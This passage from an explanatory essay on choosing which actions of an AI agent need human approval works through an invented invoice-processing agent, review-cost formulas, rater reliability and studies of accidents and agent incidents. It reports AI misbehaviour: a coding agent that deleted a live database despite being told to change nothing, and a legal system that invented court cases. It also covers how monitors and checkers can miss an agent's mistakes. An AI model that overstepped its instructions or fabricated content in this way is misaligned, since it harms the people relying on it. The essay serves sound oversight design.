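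Adding has the same problem, but careful anchors can reduce it. If each step on both scales represents a tenfold increase, the ratings behave like logarithms, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. The consequence scale already has tenfold steps. Suppose the company changes the frequency scale to match, with 1 for fewer than 10 actions a week, 2 for 10 to 99, 3 for 100 to 999 and 4 for 1,000 or more. Payments then score 7, bank details 6, reading, posting and emailing 5 each, and the summary 2. This is a sensible ranking of how much money passes through each task in a week, though it still puts payments above bank details because payments are so much more frequent.

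Adding the ratings also counts some things twice. In Thompson and Ruck's data, consequences and delay tolerance correlated at −0.60, −0.81 and −0.61 in the three specialties, so tasks with serious consequences also tended to allow less delay. A company that added both ratings would give seriousness a good deal of extra weight without deciding to.

### Thresholds and vetoes

Another approach is to set a threshold on each scale instead of combining the ratings. O\*NET OnLine classifies a task as "core" to an occupation if at least 67% of workers consider it relevant to their job and its average importance is at least 3.0. A task that falls below the relevance threshold is "supplemental", however important it is to the people who do it.

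That rule is reasonable for describing a typical worker, but a similar one would be dangerous for monitoring. If the invoice company required approval only for tasks that scored at least 3 for both frequency and consequence, it would check only payments. The bank details task would go unchecked because it scored below 3 for frequency.

Replacing "and" with "or" causes the opposite problem. If the company used the SIOP prompts' cut-offs, 3.0 for frequency or 4.0 for criticality, and treated consequence as criticality, it would have to review every task except the summary. That is 2,304 of the agent's 2,305 actions in a week.

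A veto rule lets one scale override the rest. The company could require approval for every task with a consequence of 4 or more, whatever its other ratings. This would cover payments and bank details, as most people would want. The overtrain category works similarly, since it reserves the most training for tasks with extreme consequences, even though they are usually rare. A veto would also have stopped Irons and colleagues' scoring system from recommending automation for a task they had marked as high-stakes.

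The order of the questions in a decision tree matters. If the first question is about consequence, the answer can decide the outcome by itself. If the first question is about frequency, rare tasks might drop out before anyone considers the harm they could do. Anyone reusing a tree designed for training should therefore check where it sends rare, dangerous tasks before using it for monitoring.

A veto applies no matter how reliable the agent is. If tests showed that the agent got only one payment in a million wrong, people would still have to approve every payment. That may be right when a mistake could bankrupt the company, but otherwise it wastes their time.

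A veto also doesn't determine where to put the threshold. According to Department of Energy training guidance reproduced by Integrated Publishing, if the criteria for selecting tasks are too broad, training takes a great deal of money and effort, and if they are too restrictive, untrained workers make costly errors. The department recommends involving people who know the job and its hazards, and using criteria that suit the facility's mission. This is sensible advice, but two well-informed panels could still choose different thresholds.

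### Five properties of an action

Frequency and consequence leave out a lot that matters for agents, including whether someone could trick the agent into a mistake. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a fuller set. Ghanem, a security researcher at Keele University and the University of Liverpool, is concerned with AI models that write, defend and test software. He wants five properties of an action to decide how much independence the model gets:

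- consequence, or how severe the harm would be if the action were wrong
- reversibility, or whether and how quickly someone can undo it
- time-criticality, which is high when the decision can't wait for a competent person to review it
- verifiability, or whether something independent of the model can check the result
- adversarial exposure, or whether an attacker could shape the information behind the action, or the action changes the AI system itself, for example its training data

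Frequency isn't one of the five. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important, because the damage an error does depends on whether it can be undone. His example is a coding agent that deleted a live database in 2025 despite being told to change nothing. The company was able to reverse the deletion by restoring the data from a snapshot.

The properties determine the highest level of autonomy that an action can have. Ghanem's levels run from L0, where a person does the work, to L4, where the model acts alone. They correspond roughly to the monitoring levels for an agent:

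| Highest level allowed | Conditions | Nearest monitoring level |
|---|---|---|
| L4: full autonomy | Quick to reverse, low consequence, easy to verify and little exposed to attackers | Logging |
| L3: autonomy within set limits | Only one of the L4 conditions fails; or there is no time for human review, and the action is reversible or easy to verify | Automated check with sampled review |
| L2: approval of each action | High consequence or hard to reverse, with enough time for review | Human approval |
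| L1: advice only | Hard to verify, and either high consequence or exposed to attackers | Prohibition, with a person doing the task |

Some decisions always stay with people, such as changing the limits, retraining a model or switching off a safety control.

Ghanem applies the rule to single actions rather than whole roles, so one kind of work can have several levels. An AI tester may attack an isolated copy of a system at L3, but it needs approval for each attack on the live system. A defensive model may disconnect a computer from the network at L3 if the company has tested that it can restore the connection automatically. Otherwise, a person has to approve the disconnection.

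The rule works well for most of the invoice agent's tasks. The weekly summary would qualify for L4. Payments would be L2, since they are large and hard to get back but can wait an hour for approval. Changing bank details could be L1, so a person would have to make the change. Criminals sometimes pose as suppliers and ask for payments to go to a new account, and the agent can't tell from the email alone whether the request is real. If the company first called the supplier on a number it already had, the change would be easier to verify and could move up to L2. A score based on frequency and consequence can't show that a phone call would make the task safer.

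Emailing suppliers gets worse ratings. The agent can't unsend an email, no program can reliably check whether the email is right, and a dishonest supplier could influence what the agent writes. Under a strict reading of the rule, the agent could only draft emails for a person to send, even though most mistakes in them would do little harm. The L1 conditions don't account for actions that are exposed to attackers but can't do much damage.

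The conditions also overlap. A high-consequence action that is easy to reverse, easy to verify and safe from attackers qualifies for L3 because it fails only one of the L4 conditions, but it also meets the description of L2. A company would need its own rule for such cases, and the stricter level is the safer default.

Ghanem lets a named person accountable for the system define "high" and "low", and acknowledges that this makes it harder to compare organisations. His paper makes an argument about software security and reports no experiment, and nobody has shown that the framework's five properties sort an office agent's actions correctly. The framework is most useful as a checklist for a panel rating an agent's tasks, especially its questions about verification and attackers.

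### When a review is worth its cost

Where the losses are in money, the company can work out the cut-off instead of choosing it. Suppose an action goes wrong with probability *p*, each mistake costs *L* on average, and a reviewer catches a share *c* of the mistakes in time. Reviewing one action then prevents an average loss of *p* × *L* × *c*. If one review costs *r*, it is worth doing when

*p* × *L* × *c* > *r*

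The formula's first two terms are the ones in Annett and Duncan's rule for breaking down tasks. The formula also includes the quality and cost of the review.

Suppose the invoice company's reviewers catch 80% of mistakes and each review costs $3 of their time. The other figures are also invented:

| Task | Actions a week | Error rate | Loss per error | Loss prevented per review | Worth $3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
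| Read an invoice | 1,000 | 1% | $5 | $0.04 | No |
| Post a ledger entry | 800 | 1% | $40 | $0.32 | No |
| Email a supplier | 200 | 1% | $100 | $0.80 | No |
| Release a payment | 300 | 0.2% | $4,000 | $6.40 | Yes |
| Change a supplier's bank details | 4 | 0.5% | $50,000 | $200 | Yes |
| File the weekly summary | 1 | 5% | $20 | $0.80 | No |

Only payments and changes to bank details qualify for review, and reviewing a change to bank details is worth about 30 times as much as reviewing a payment. The summary has the highest error rate, but its mistakes do too little harm to justify review.

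The formula should not include frequency. If the agent takes an action *n* times a week, reviewing all of them prevents *n* times the loss at *n* times the cost, so *n* cancels out. Frequency determines the number of reviews, and so how many reviewers the company needs, but it doesn't make any one action more worth reviewing. This is why adding or multiplying by frequency gave odd results.

The choice of rule makes a large difference to the company's costs:

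| What people review | Reviews a week | Cost of reviews | Loss prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2,305 | $6,915 | $3,177 | −$3,738 |
| Tasks with a product of at least 10 | 1,100 | $3,300 | $2,176 | −$1,124 |
| Tasks where the formula favours review | 304 | $912 | $2,720 | +$1,808 |

Multiplying the ratings leads to more than three times as many reviews as the formula and prevents less harm. Most of the waste is in the ledger entries, which cost $2,400 a week to review and save $256. The four changes of bank details would cost $12 to review and save $800.

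The formula can also turn a rough category into a condition that a program can test. If the loss from a wrong payment equals the amount paid, a review is worth $3 only for payments above $1,875. The company could split "Release a payment" at that amount and release smaller payments without review. This assumes that the agent is equally reliable with small and large payments, which the company should test.

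#### Uncertain error rates

The formula's weak point is its inputs. Within a week, the company can estimate the agent's error rate for reading invoices, since it should see about ten mistakes in 1,000 readings. For bank details, an error rate of 0.5% means about one mistake a year, so it would take many years of records to tell whether the true rate is 0.5% or 0.1%. Test runs help only if the made-up requests are as tricky as real ones.

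The company doesn't need an exact error rate, because it can use the formula to calculate the rate below which review stops being worthwhile. For changes to bank details, that threshold is 0.0075%, or about one mistake in 13,000 changes, so the estimate of 0.5% could be more than 60 times too high without changing the decision. The margin is much smaller for payments, where the threshold is about 0.09%, a little under half the estimate. If a new model made half as many mistakes, the decision would be almost evenly balanced.

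Expert ratings are useful here even though they are imprecise. An expert who can't say whether a mistake with bank details would cost $30,000 or $80,000 can still put it in the top category, and either figure leads to the same decision. Experts should spend their time on the tasks near the cut-off, where a modest change in an estimate would change the decision.

#### Sampled reviews and automated checks

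The reason to review only a sample of the agent's work is to learn its error rate. Cost alone can't justify sampling, because reviewing a tenth of the ledger entries costs a tenth as much as reviewing them all and prevents a tenth as much harm. If each review prevents more loss than it costs, it makes sense to review every entry, and otherwise to review none. Checking 20 ledger entries a week would cost $60 and prevent only $6.40 of loss, but reviewers would find about eight mistakes over a year. They would also find out from the sample if the agent got much worse after an update. The company would be paying a net $53.60 a week for that information, and may well think it worth the money.

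Automated checks are cheap enough to cover tasks that people can't. Suppose a second model could check an action for 5 cents. It might share the agent's blind spots, and Ghanem proposes a way to measure this. The company divides the share of the agent's mistakes that the checker misses by the share it misses of mistakes from another source. A ratio of 1 means that the checker misses both kinds at the same rate. If the checker misses 20% of planted mistakes and the ratio is 2, it misses 40% of the agent's mistakes and catches 60%.

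Even at a 60% catch rate, checking a ledger entry would prevent 24 cents of loss for 5 cents, and checking an email would prevent 60 cents. Checking the reading of an invoice would prevent only 3 cents, so the company could just log that task. The company would have overestimated all these benefits if it had tested the checker only on planted mistakes.

Frequency does matter once the cost of building a check is included. If each check costs $1,000 to build, the ledger check would save $152 a week after running costs and pay for itself in about seven weeks. The email check would save $110 a week and take about nine weeks. A check on the weekly summary would take 35 years. So the company might have people approve payments and bank changes, use automated checks for ledger entries and emails, and only log the rest.

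#### Better reviews and unaffordable losses

The share of mistakes that reviewers catch depends on what they look at. A reviewer who sees only the email asking for new bank details may be fooled by it just as the agent was, and might catch far fewer than 80% of the bad changes. Calling the supplier would take longer, but even a $20 call would be well worth it for a task where a good review prevents $200 of loss. For payments, a $20 check would cost more than it saved.

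Reversibility also affects the formula. Catching a mistake after the action has taken effect prevents only the part of the loss that the company can still recover. A wrong ledger entry found later may cost almost nothing to correct. The company may recover very little of a payment that has already left the account, so payments need approval beforehand. A change of bank details falls in between, because a review later the same day is nearly as good as prior approval if the next payment doesn't go out until the following day.

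The formula treats a 1% chance of losing $100,000 as equal to a certain loss of $1,000. A large company can absorb an occasional $100,000 loss, but the same loss could force a small one to close. The average can also hide a rare disaster. For example, if most mistakes with bank details cost little but one in a hundred costs $5 million, the average is about $50,000. A company should therefore use a veto for losses it couldn't survive and for harms it can't or shouldn't put a price on, such as injuries, and use the formula for everything else.

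## Who should rate an agent's tasks, and how far raters agree

A veto on tasks with a consequence rating of 4 or more is only as reliable as the ratings. The invoice company's finance manager might rate changing a supplier's bank details a 5. An engineer who sees only a one-line database update might rate it a 3, and the agent could then make the change unchecked. The company has to decide who should rate the tasks and how many raters it needs.

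### Measuring how far raters agree

Interrater reliability measures how consistently different raters rank the same tasks. It normally runs from 0, where the ratings are unrelated, to 1, where everyone ranks the tasks identically.

Raters can be highly reliable and still give different scores. Suppose the finance manager rates ledger entries, payments and bank details 2, 4 and 5, and the IT manager rates them 1, 3 and 4. The IT manager's ratings are always one point lower, so the two sets are perfectly consistent. But under the veto, 300 payments a week would need approval if the finance manager's ratings were used, and none of them would if the IT manager's were. Psychologists call the closeness of the scores themselves interrater agreement, and a scheme with a fixed cut-off needs it as well as reliability.

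Averaging several people's ratings makes the result more reliable, because their individual quirks partly cancel out. If a single rater's reliability is *s*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability *R* of the average of *k* raters:

*R* = (*k* × *s*) ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *s*)

If a single rater's reliability is 0.3, the average of five raters' scores has a reliability of 1.5/2.2, or 0.68. Ten raters bring it to 0.81 and twenty to 0.90. The first few extra raters help the most, and going from ten to twenty doubles the work for a fairly small gain.

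Dierdorff and Wilson combined 299 reliability estimates from 46 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability* (2003). Ratings of specific tasks averaged an interrater reliability of 0.77, compared with 0.61 for general activities such as supervising other people's work. This supports writing narrow task statements, although the advantage disappeared when they adjusted the figures to small panels and shorter lists. *Effects of descriptor specificity and observability on incumbent work analysis ratings* (2009), a study of 47,137 workers, also found that ratings were less reliable when people judged vague, hard-to-observe things such as personality traits.

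The averages hide a lot of variation. Dierdorff and Wilson's 80% range for the true reliability of task ratings runs from 0.45 to 1.00.

They also compared three kinds of rater. Technical experts here are supervisors, trainers and senior managers:

| Who rated the tasks | Average sample per estimate | Reliability, uncorrected | Adjusted to 5 raters and 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who hold the job | 244 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
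| Professional job analysts | 16 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Technical experts | 9 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

Dierdorff and Wilson's conclusion that job holders are the least reliable raters holds only for the adjusted figures. In the unadjusted figures, which come from much larger samples, job holders are the most reliable. The adjustment uses the Spearman-Brown formula for both the number of raters and the length of the task list, so it can raise or lower a figure. The invoice company might have five accounts clerks to ask, so it should expect a reliability closer to 0.39 than to 0.77. The figures for analysts and technical experts come from only ten and nine estimates respectively, so the gap between them may not mean much.

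Reliability also depended on the scale. Without corrections, it averaged 0.77 for importance, 0.70 for frequency, 0.67 for time spent and 0.63 for difficulty. The analysis didn't cover consequence of error. Importance is the nearest substitute, but its average comes from only 11 estimates.

### Why raters can agree and still be wrong

Ten clerks might all give bank details a 2, because none of them has ever seen a change go wrong. Their ratings would be highly reliable and badly mistaken. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, make this point about language models by splitting each rating into four parts:

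rating = true value + error shared by all raters + this rater's own bias + random error

Averaging over more raters reduces the last two parts but not the shared error. Comparing raters with each other can't reveal the shared error either, because it is the same in every rating.

To check whether ratings are accurate, somebody has to compare them with an outside measure. *Job Analysis Ratings and Criterion-Related Validity* (2019) used 48 earlier studies, in four samples, to test whether the skills and traits that experts rated as important for a job were also the ones whose tests best predicted performance in it. In three of the four samples the correlation was around 0.5, which is quite strong. The best ratings seemed to come from supervisors and from people who said they knew the job extremely well, while years in the job made no difference. These results are encouraging about expert judgement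 in general, but knowing which skills make a good accounts clerk is different from knowing which of the clerk's mistakes would do the most harm.

Morgeson and Campion (1997), in *Social and Cognitive Sources of Potential Inaccuracy in Job Analysis*, list 16 things that could make ratings inaccurate. Six are social, such as pressure to conform, and ten are cognitive, such as carelessness and information overload. Morgeson and Campion took most of the list from other areas of psychology and don't claim to know how large each effect is in job analysis. Several seem likely to make ratings of an agent's tasks less accurate too.

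Self-interest can distort ratings. Morgeson and Campion expect some of the worst distortions when raters' pay depends on the result, since workers then have a reason to make their jobs sound demanding. With agents, self-interest would often push ratings down instead. A vendor that advertises an agent as able to run unattended has a reason to prefer fewer approval steps, and so does a manager who has promised savings. Either could lower a rating without lying, because there is usually room to argue that a 4 should be a 3. Both should provide facts about the agent, but the company shouldn't let their ratings decide whether a task needs approval.

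Raters without a stake may still give the answers they think the company wants. An invitation that describes the project as "cutting unnecessary approvals" could lower their scores.

In meetings, junior staff may go along with a senior manager, and the resulting consensus looks like reliability. Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows, so the one person who knows that the bank won't recall a payment after 5 p.m. might never mention it. Morgeson and Campion note that combining individual judgements is often at least as accurate as a group discussion. The company could have people rate alone, average their scores, and ask anyone whose score is far from the rest to explain it in writing.

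Carelessness is easier to detect. Morgeson and Campion describe a study by Green and Stutzman, who included five irrelevant tasks in a questionnaire for 290 workers, 57% of whom reported spending time on tasks they could not have performed. The invoice company could include a few actions that its agent has no tool for, and discard the ratings of anyone who says the agent does them often. It should also keep the questionnaire short, because long ones make people more careless. In the earlier example, each of the ten raters would have to make 3,000 judgements.

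Another difficulty in rating consequence of error, Morgeson and Campion note, is that raters often have to guess because they have never made the mistake. A clerk who has changed bank details for ten years without trouble has no bad outcome to remember. Showing raters a few real cases of payment fraud would help, as long as they also see some minor mistakes, because a vivid story can make a rare event seem common.

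### Who counts as an expert on an agent's job

For human jobs, the usual experts are the people who do the work. An agent's job has no obvious equivalent, and each candidate knows only part of what the company needs:

| Possible rater | Knows most about | Likely to miss | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker who used to do the task | What mistakes cost and how people notice them | Mistakes that people rarely make but models do | May want to keep the task, or get rid of it |
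| Developer or vendor | How the agent fails and what its tools can do | What happens inside the customer's business | Approval steps make the product less attractive |
| Manager who deploys the agent | Permissions, backups and the cost of reviews | Exceptions that staff handle informally | May have promised savings |
| People affected, such as suppliers | Harm outside the company | How the agent and its safeguards work | Bear the harm but don't pay for the reviews |
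| Language model | A little about almost every kind of work | The company's own systems and customers | May share the agent's blind spots |

It makes sense to divide the questions among raters by expertise. Former clerks and a few suppliers could rate consequence, IT staff could rate reversibility, and security staff could rate how easily an outsider could trick the agent. But fewer people would then answer each question, so each average would be less reliable. A company with only two IT staff can't add more IT raters, but it can replace some opinions with tests. For example, it could delete a dummy record and time how long it takes to restore.

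*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of rater can matter. The researchers asked workers and AI experts about the same tasks and published the results as a database called WORKBank. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 workers in 104 occupations rated tasks from O\*NET that could be done on a computer. Workers first talked through their work in a recorded mini-interview, then rated only the tasks they had done themselves. They scored how much they wanted AI to take over each task and how much human involvement it would need, from H1 (the agent does it alone) to H5 (the agent needs a person throughout). Another 52 people who researched or built AI agents used the same scales to judge what current systems could do, with at least two of them rating each of the 844 tasks.

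Workers and experts chose the same level of human involvement for only 26.9% of the tasks. Workers wanted more involvement than the experts thought necessary for 47.5% of tasks, and less for about a quarter. How much workers wanted a task automated correlated only weakly (0.17) with whether experts thought AI could do it.

Some of this gap arises because workers were asked what they wanted and experts were asked what was feasible. But the experts didn't agree very well with each other either. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.54 for what AI could do and 0.51 for human involvement. This was despite the researchers using extra reviews to keep the ratings of each task close together.

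Workers' ratings varied even more. After adjusting for differences such as age, income and attitudes to AI, Shao and colleagues found that only about 5% of the remaining variation in workers' desire for automation came from differences between tasks. If we treat 0.05 as the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.34 for ten raters, and reaching 0.8 would take 76 raters. The share from differences between tasks rose to about 40% for a subset of 238 tasks, but the researchers had chosen those tasks partly because workers agreed about them.

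How much people want to hand over a task depends partly on taste. Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed or tasks whose loss might threaten their jobs. Raters should agree more about the consequences of a mistake, because they can check some of the facts. The company should therefore ask its staff how serious a mistake would be rather than how much they would like the agent to do.

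### Language models as raters

A language model can rate thousands of tasks, which would avoid boring human raters with a 3,000-judgement questionnaire. Recent studies show that models can rank tasks fairly consistently, but that their scores depend heavily on the model and the prompt.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, had two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rate all 18,796 task statements in O\*NET. The models used a four-level scale, from no meaningful role for an agent to full delegation, where a person only assigns the task and accepts the result. Agreement was measured with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and counts large differences more heavily than small ones. Kappa was 0.77 between the two models, and 0.85 between their combined rating and human ratings of 300 tasks made without seeing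 the models' answers.

That is high, but the human raters were a group led by one of the authors, with help from students, not people who did the jobs. Nobody recorded who rated which task, so it is impossible to tell how well the humans agreed with each other.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño explain that the remaining disagreements were almost entirely about whether a person still had to check the agent's work, which a monitoring scheme has to decide. The human raters put 50 tasks at full delegation, and the models, which were more cautious, put 42 of those one level lower. The overall score of 0.85 does not show that the disagreements were concentrated on this question.

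Sonnet's ratings also depended on the prompt. When the researchers used a standard prompt telling Sonnet it was a coding agent with tools, the share of tasks it considered at least partly delegable rose from 38% to 57%, and its agreement with the human ratings fell from 0.85 to 0.61. Haiku's ratings barely changed. This is a good reason not to let an agent rate its own tasks during its normal work, when its instructions already describe it as an agent. The number of tasks per prompt also made a difference. In a pilot, Sonnet's ratings of 25 tasks at once had a kappa of only 0.60 with its ratings of the same tasks one at a time.

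Averaging ratings from more models makes the ranking of tasks more reliable. Henseke and colleagues had nine models from three companies rate how much generative AI could help with 1,100 combinations of task and occupation. Correlations between pairs of models' rankings ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. One model's ratings had a reliability of 0.75, and the average of all nine had a reliability of 0.96, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts.

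The scores themselves were far less stable. Depending on the model, the share of British jobs that scored above 0.5 for exposure to AI ranged from under 0.1% to 38%. If a company chose a cut-off using one model, another model could flag almost nothing, or several times as much. Staying with one vendor wouldn't avoid the problem, since different versions of Google's models differed in their rankings as much as models from different vendors did.

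The company could instead set the cut-off separately for each model, using tasks that people already agree on. If its staff agree that payments need approval and ledger entries don't, the cut-off should fall between the model's scores for those two. If the model scores ledger entries higher than payments, no cut-off will work and the company shouldn't use that model. It should repeat the check whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

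Neither study had models rate how serious a mistake would be, so the agreement figures may not apply to consequence of error. O\*NET's recent practice suggests how a company could check whether they do. *Using a Hybrid Artificial Intelligence-Expert Method to Develop Work Style Ratings* (Putka, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how O\*NET now rates the personality traits that suit each occupation. The team collected experts' ratings for a sample of occupations and compared several rating methods against them. It then used a language model to draft ratings for every occupation, and reviewed the drafts before finalising them.

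The invoice company could do the same on a smaller scale, with several people rating perhaps 50 of its task statements and a model rating the full list. The people should finish before they see the model's scores, which might influence them. The company should choose the 50 deliberately so that they include rare and dangerous tasks, such as changing bank details. A random sample could easily miss those tasks, and then a model that badly underrated them would still appear to agree with the human raters.

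## Whether task ratings predict where harm occurs

Nobody appears to have tested whether ratings of an agent's tasks predict later harm. The closest evidence seems to be the US Air Force's 1984 study of accidents at work.

### The Air Force's accident records

The Air Force wanted to know which tasks most needed safety training. Thompson and Ruck chose three specialties with many accidents on the ground: aircraft armament (mostly loading weapons onto planes), fire protection and fuels. They mailed task lists to supervisors, with one rating scale per questionnaire. Between 34 and 803 supervisors used each scale.

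Five experts in each specialty then read the accident reports covering July 1975 to June 1978 and decided as a group which task or tasks the airman had been doing at the time. For armament, Thompson and Ruck used the first 18 months of reports to build their model and kept the rest to check it.

| | Aircraft armament | Fire protection | Fuels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks on the list | 527 | 484 | 374 |
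| Tasks with at least one accident | 22 | 23 | 23 |
| Accidents, counted once for each task involved | 54 | 88 | 103 |
| **Correlation with a task's number of accidents** | | | |
| Consequence of error | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Hazard potential | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Difficulty | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Share of working time spent on the task | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Share of airmen who do the task | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

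The supervisors' ratings of consequences were only weakly related to where accidents happened. Even in armament, where the link was strongest, they accounted for only about 3% of the variation in accident numbers, compared with 23% for time spent. Once a model included hazard and exposure, adding consequences, delay tolerance, difficulty and the airmen's rank didn't significantly improve its predictions of accident numbers in any specialty.

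Disagreement among the supervisors doesn't explain this, because with 50 raters, reliability was between 0.89 and 0.98 on every scale. But a company is unlikely to find 50 people to rate its invoice agent. By the Spearman-Brown formula, one supervisor's ratings of consequence of error would have a reliability of only about 0.15 to 0.24. Ten supervisors would reach 0.64 to 0.76, and reaching 0.8 would take 13 to 23.

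### Number of accidents and damage per mistake

The supervisors rated consequence of error, the scale that a monitoring scheme relies on most, by how serious the result would be if someone did a task badly. Thompson and Ruck counted how often accidents happened, so the ratings could be accurate about severity despite these poor correlations.

The invented figures for the invoice company show how far apart the two can be:

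| Task | Consequence rating | Mistakes a week | Loss a week | Average loss per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | 1 | 10 | $50 | $0.05 |
| Post a ledger entry | 2 | 8 | $320 | $0.40 |
| Email a supplier | 2 | 2 | $200 | $1 |
| Release a payment | 4 | 0.6 | $2,400 | $8 |
| Change a supplier's bank details | 5 | 0.02 | $1,000 | $250 |
| File the weekly summary | 1 | 0.05 | $1 | $1 |

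Every consequence rating here is correct because it matches the loss per mistake, but the ratings have a correlation of about −0.5 with the number of mistakes. Anyone who judged the ratings against the number of mistakes would discard them and monitor invoice reading most closely. The last column is the one to use when deciding whether to check an action.

So a weak correlation with accident numbers is partly what we should expect even from good ratings. It would be more worrying if the ratings also failed to predict how much each accident cost. Thompson and Ruck used the costs in the accident reports to estimate what training would save, but they didn't compare those costs with the consequence ratings. The comparison would have been rough, because each specialty had so few accident tasks, but it would have been more relevant to deciding which actions to monitor.

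Some of the accidents also weren't caused by mistakes in the task, and agents don't have accidents of that kind. The experts recorded what the airman was doing at the time, so a slip while inspecting a fuel tank would be recorded under the inspection task even if the airman did the inspection perfectly.

Exposure predicted accidents better, but it predicts the total for a task, not the danger each time someone does it. In fire protection, 53 of the 88 accidents happened while airmen were driving fire-fighting vehicles. In fuels, 40 of the 103 happened while they were driving tank trucks. Driving may be dangerous, or airmen may simply do a lot of it. Thompson and Ruck couldn't tell which without knowing how many times airmen did each task. They considered predicting the risk each time a task was done, but those counts didn't exist and there was no time to collect them, whereas an AI agent's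 logs can supply them.

### Selecting tasks in advance

The ratings of hazard potential did better than the correlations suggest. In armament, 91% of the accident tasks had above-average hazard ratings, and in the other two specialties 96% did. A cut-off at the average isn't very selective, though. Thompson and Ruck also ranked the tasks by the number of accidents their models predicted, which shows what a shorter list would have caught:

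| Ranking based on | Share of tasks selected | Accidents covered: armament | Fire protection | Fuels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard ratings | Top 10% | 67% | 8% | 21% |
| Hazard ratings | Top 20% | 81% | 82% | 63% |
| Exposure | Top 10% | 61% | 69% | 63% |
| Exposure | Top 20% | 67% | 75% | 86% |
| Both | Top 10% | 69% | 73% | 65% |
| Both | Top 20% | 89% | 78% | 72% |

The jump from 8% to 82% in fire protection comes mainly from one task, driving fire-fighting vehicles, which accounted for 60% of the accidents. That task must have ranked between the top 10% and the top 20% for hazard, so a slightly stricter cut-off would have missed most of the accidents. When a single task accounts for most of the accidents, a scheme's apparent success can depend on which side of the cut-off that task falls on.

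For armament, Thompson and Ruck also used cost to choose a cut-off. They assumed that special safety training would cost $10 per task and halve the cost of accidents on each task it covered. With no training, accidents cost $18,162. Training for every task would reduce the combined cost of training and accidents to $14,351. Training for only 78 of the 527 tasks was the cheapest option, at $10,428.

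Those 78 tasks included 19 of the 21 that had had accidents (the study's main count is 22) and 59 that hadn't. They made up 15% of all the tasks, so a random choice of 78 would have included about three accident tasks. The cost figures imply that the selected tasks accounted for about 94% of the accident costs.

Thompson and Ruck's result overstates how well task ratings predict accidents, because they tested their model on the same accidents they had used to fit it. The model had ten terms, including squares and products of the ratings, to explain accidents on 22 tasks. A model that flexible can fit accidents that were partly due to chance.

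On the later accidents, which were a fairer test, the correlation between predicted and actual accident numbers fell from 0.83 to 0.47. Exposure alone reached 0.46 and hazard alone 0.37. The supervisors' judgement therefore had some predictive value by itself, but it added almost nothing once the researchers knew how much time airmen spent on each task and how many did it. Thompson and Ruck still recommended using both because a model that included expert opinion seemed more credible, which may make people more willing to accept the list.

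The formula also transferred poorly. When Thompson and Ruck applied the weights from one specialty to another, the correlations ranged from 0.81 to −0.27. The fire protection weights worked well in armament, but the fuels weights gave negative correlations in both of the other specialties, so tasks with higher predicted risk tended to have fewer accidents. The researchers thought the prospects for a general formula were "dim". A company that tuned a formula on its billing agent would be unwise to use it on its hiring agent without retesting it.

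### Matching AI incidents to job tasks

The Air Force needed a panel to match accidents to tasks, but a language model can now do much of that work. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) starts with 1,256 incidents from a public database that relies mostly on news reports. A model identified 286 that had happened at work, then matched 214 of those to 93 of 171 task statements from O\*NET.

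The researchers checked the matches for 100 incidents by hand. At first, the kappa between the model and the researchers was 0.76, mainly because the model matched incidents to plausible tasks from the wrong sector. After they changed the prompt, kappa rose to 0.97. This is probably a little high, since they used the same 100 incidents to improve the prompt and to test it. Even so, a company with hundreds of incident reports could probably sort them by task quickly this way.

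The researchers also asked 202 workers to rate what an AI system should be like when it did each task, for instance whether it should be imaginative or practical. They didn't collect ratings of consequences. In 179 of the 214 incidents, the language model judged that the system had shown a trait the workers didn't want, and that the incident wouldn't have happened without it. In legal research, for example, workers wanted a practical system, but the system invented court cases. These judgments are a fair description of what went wrong, but they hardly predict it. Knowing that lawyers don't want invented cases doesn't help anyone decide which tasks to monitor.

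The study also does not show which tasks are dangerous. Seventy-eight of the 171 tasks had no reported incidents, but they might be safe, rarely given to AI, or unlikely to make the news when they go wrong. The list also included only core tasks that workers often do on a computer. That limit was sensible for a survey, but it would exclude the rare, high-stakes tasks that a monitoring scheme most needs to find.

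The data could still support a simple first test. Experts who hadn't seen the incidents could rate the 171 tasks for consequence of error, and someone else could score the harm in each report. If the higher-rated tasks had worse incidents, that would be some evidence that the ratings predict severity, even without exposure counts.

### How serious agents' mistakes are

Most of an agent's mistakes never reach the news. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. They used a language model to find episodes where the developer objected to or corrected something the agent had done, and it found 16,118. In 90.5% of these, the only harm was extra effort for the developer or lost trust. In 8.4%, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse, and in only 11 episodes (0.07%) it did damage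 that was hard to reverse.

Failures found through bug reports look much more severe. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, confirmed 547 safety failures among problems that users had reported on GitHub. They rated 326 of them, or 60%, as high or critical in severity. The two studies used different scales, but much of the gap probably exists because developers are more likely to report losing three weeks of work than having to repeat an instruction.

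Incident reports also lack a count of the actions that went well. Over 65% of the failures that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed happened during bug fixing or setup and configuration, but those tasks may be especially dangerous or just common. Of the 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 44% were writes, 39% deletions and 17% leaks of secrets. Coding agents probably write files far more often than they delete them, so a single deletion may well be riskier than a single write, but confirming that would require knowing how many of each the agents carried out.

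The session logs contain one result that supports rating tasks in advance. Tang and colleagues recorded where the damage occurred, and their percentages convert into these counts:

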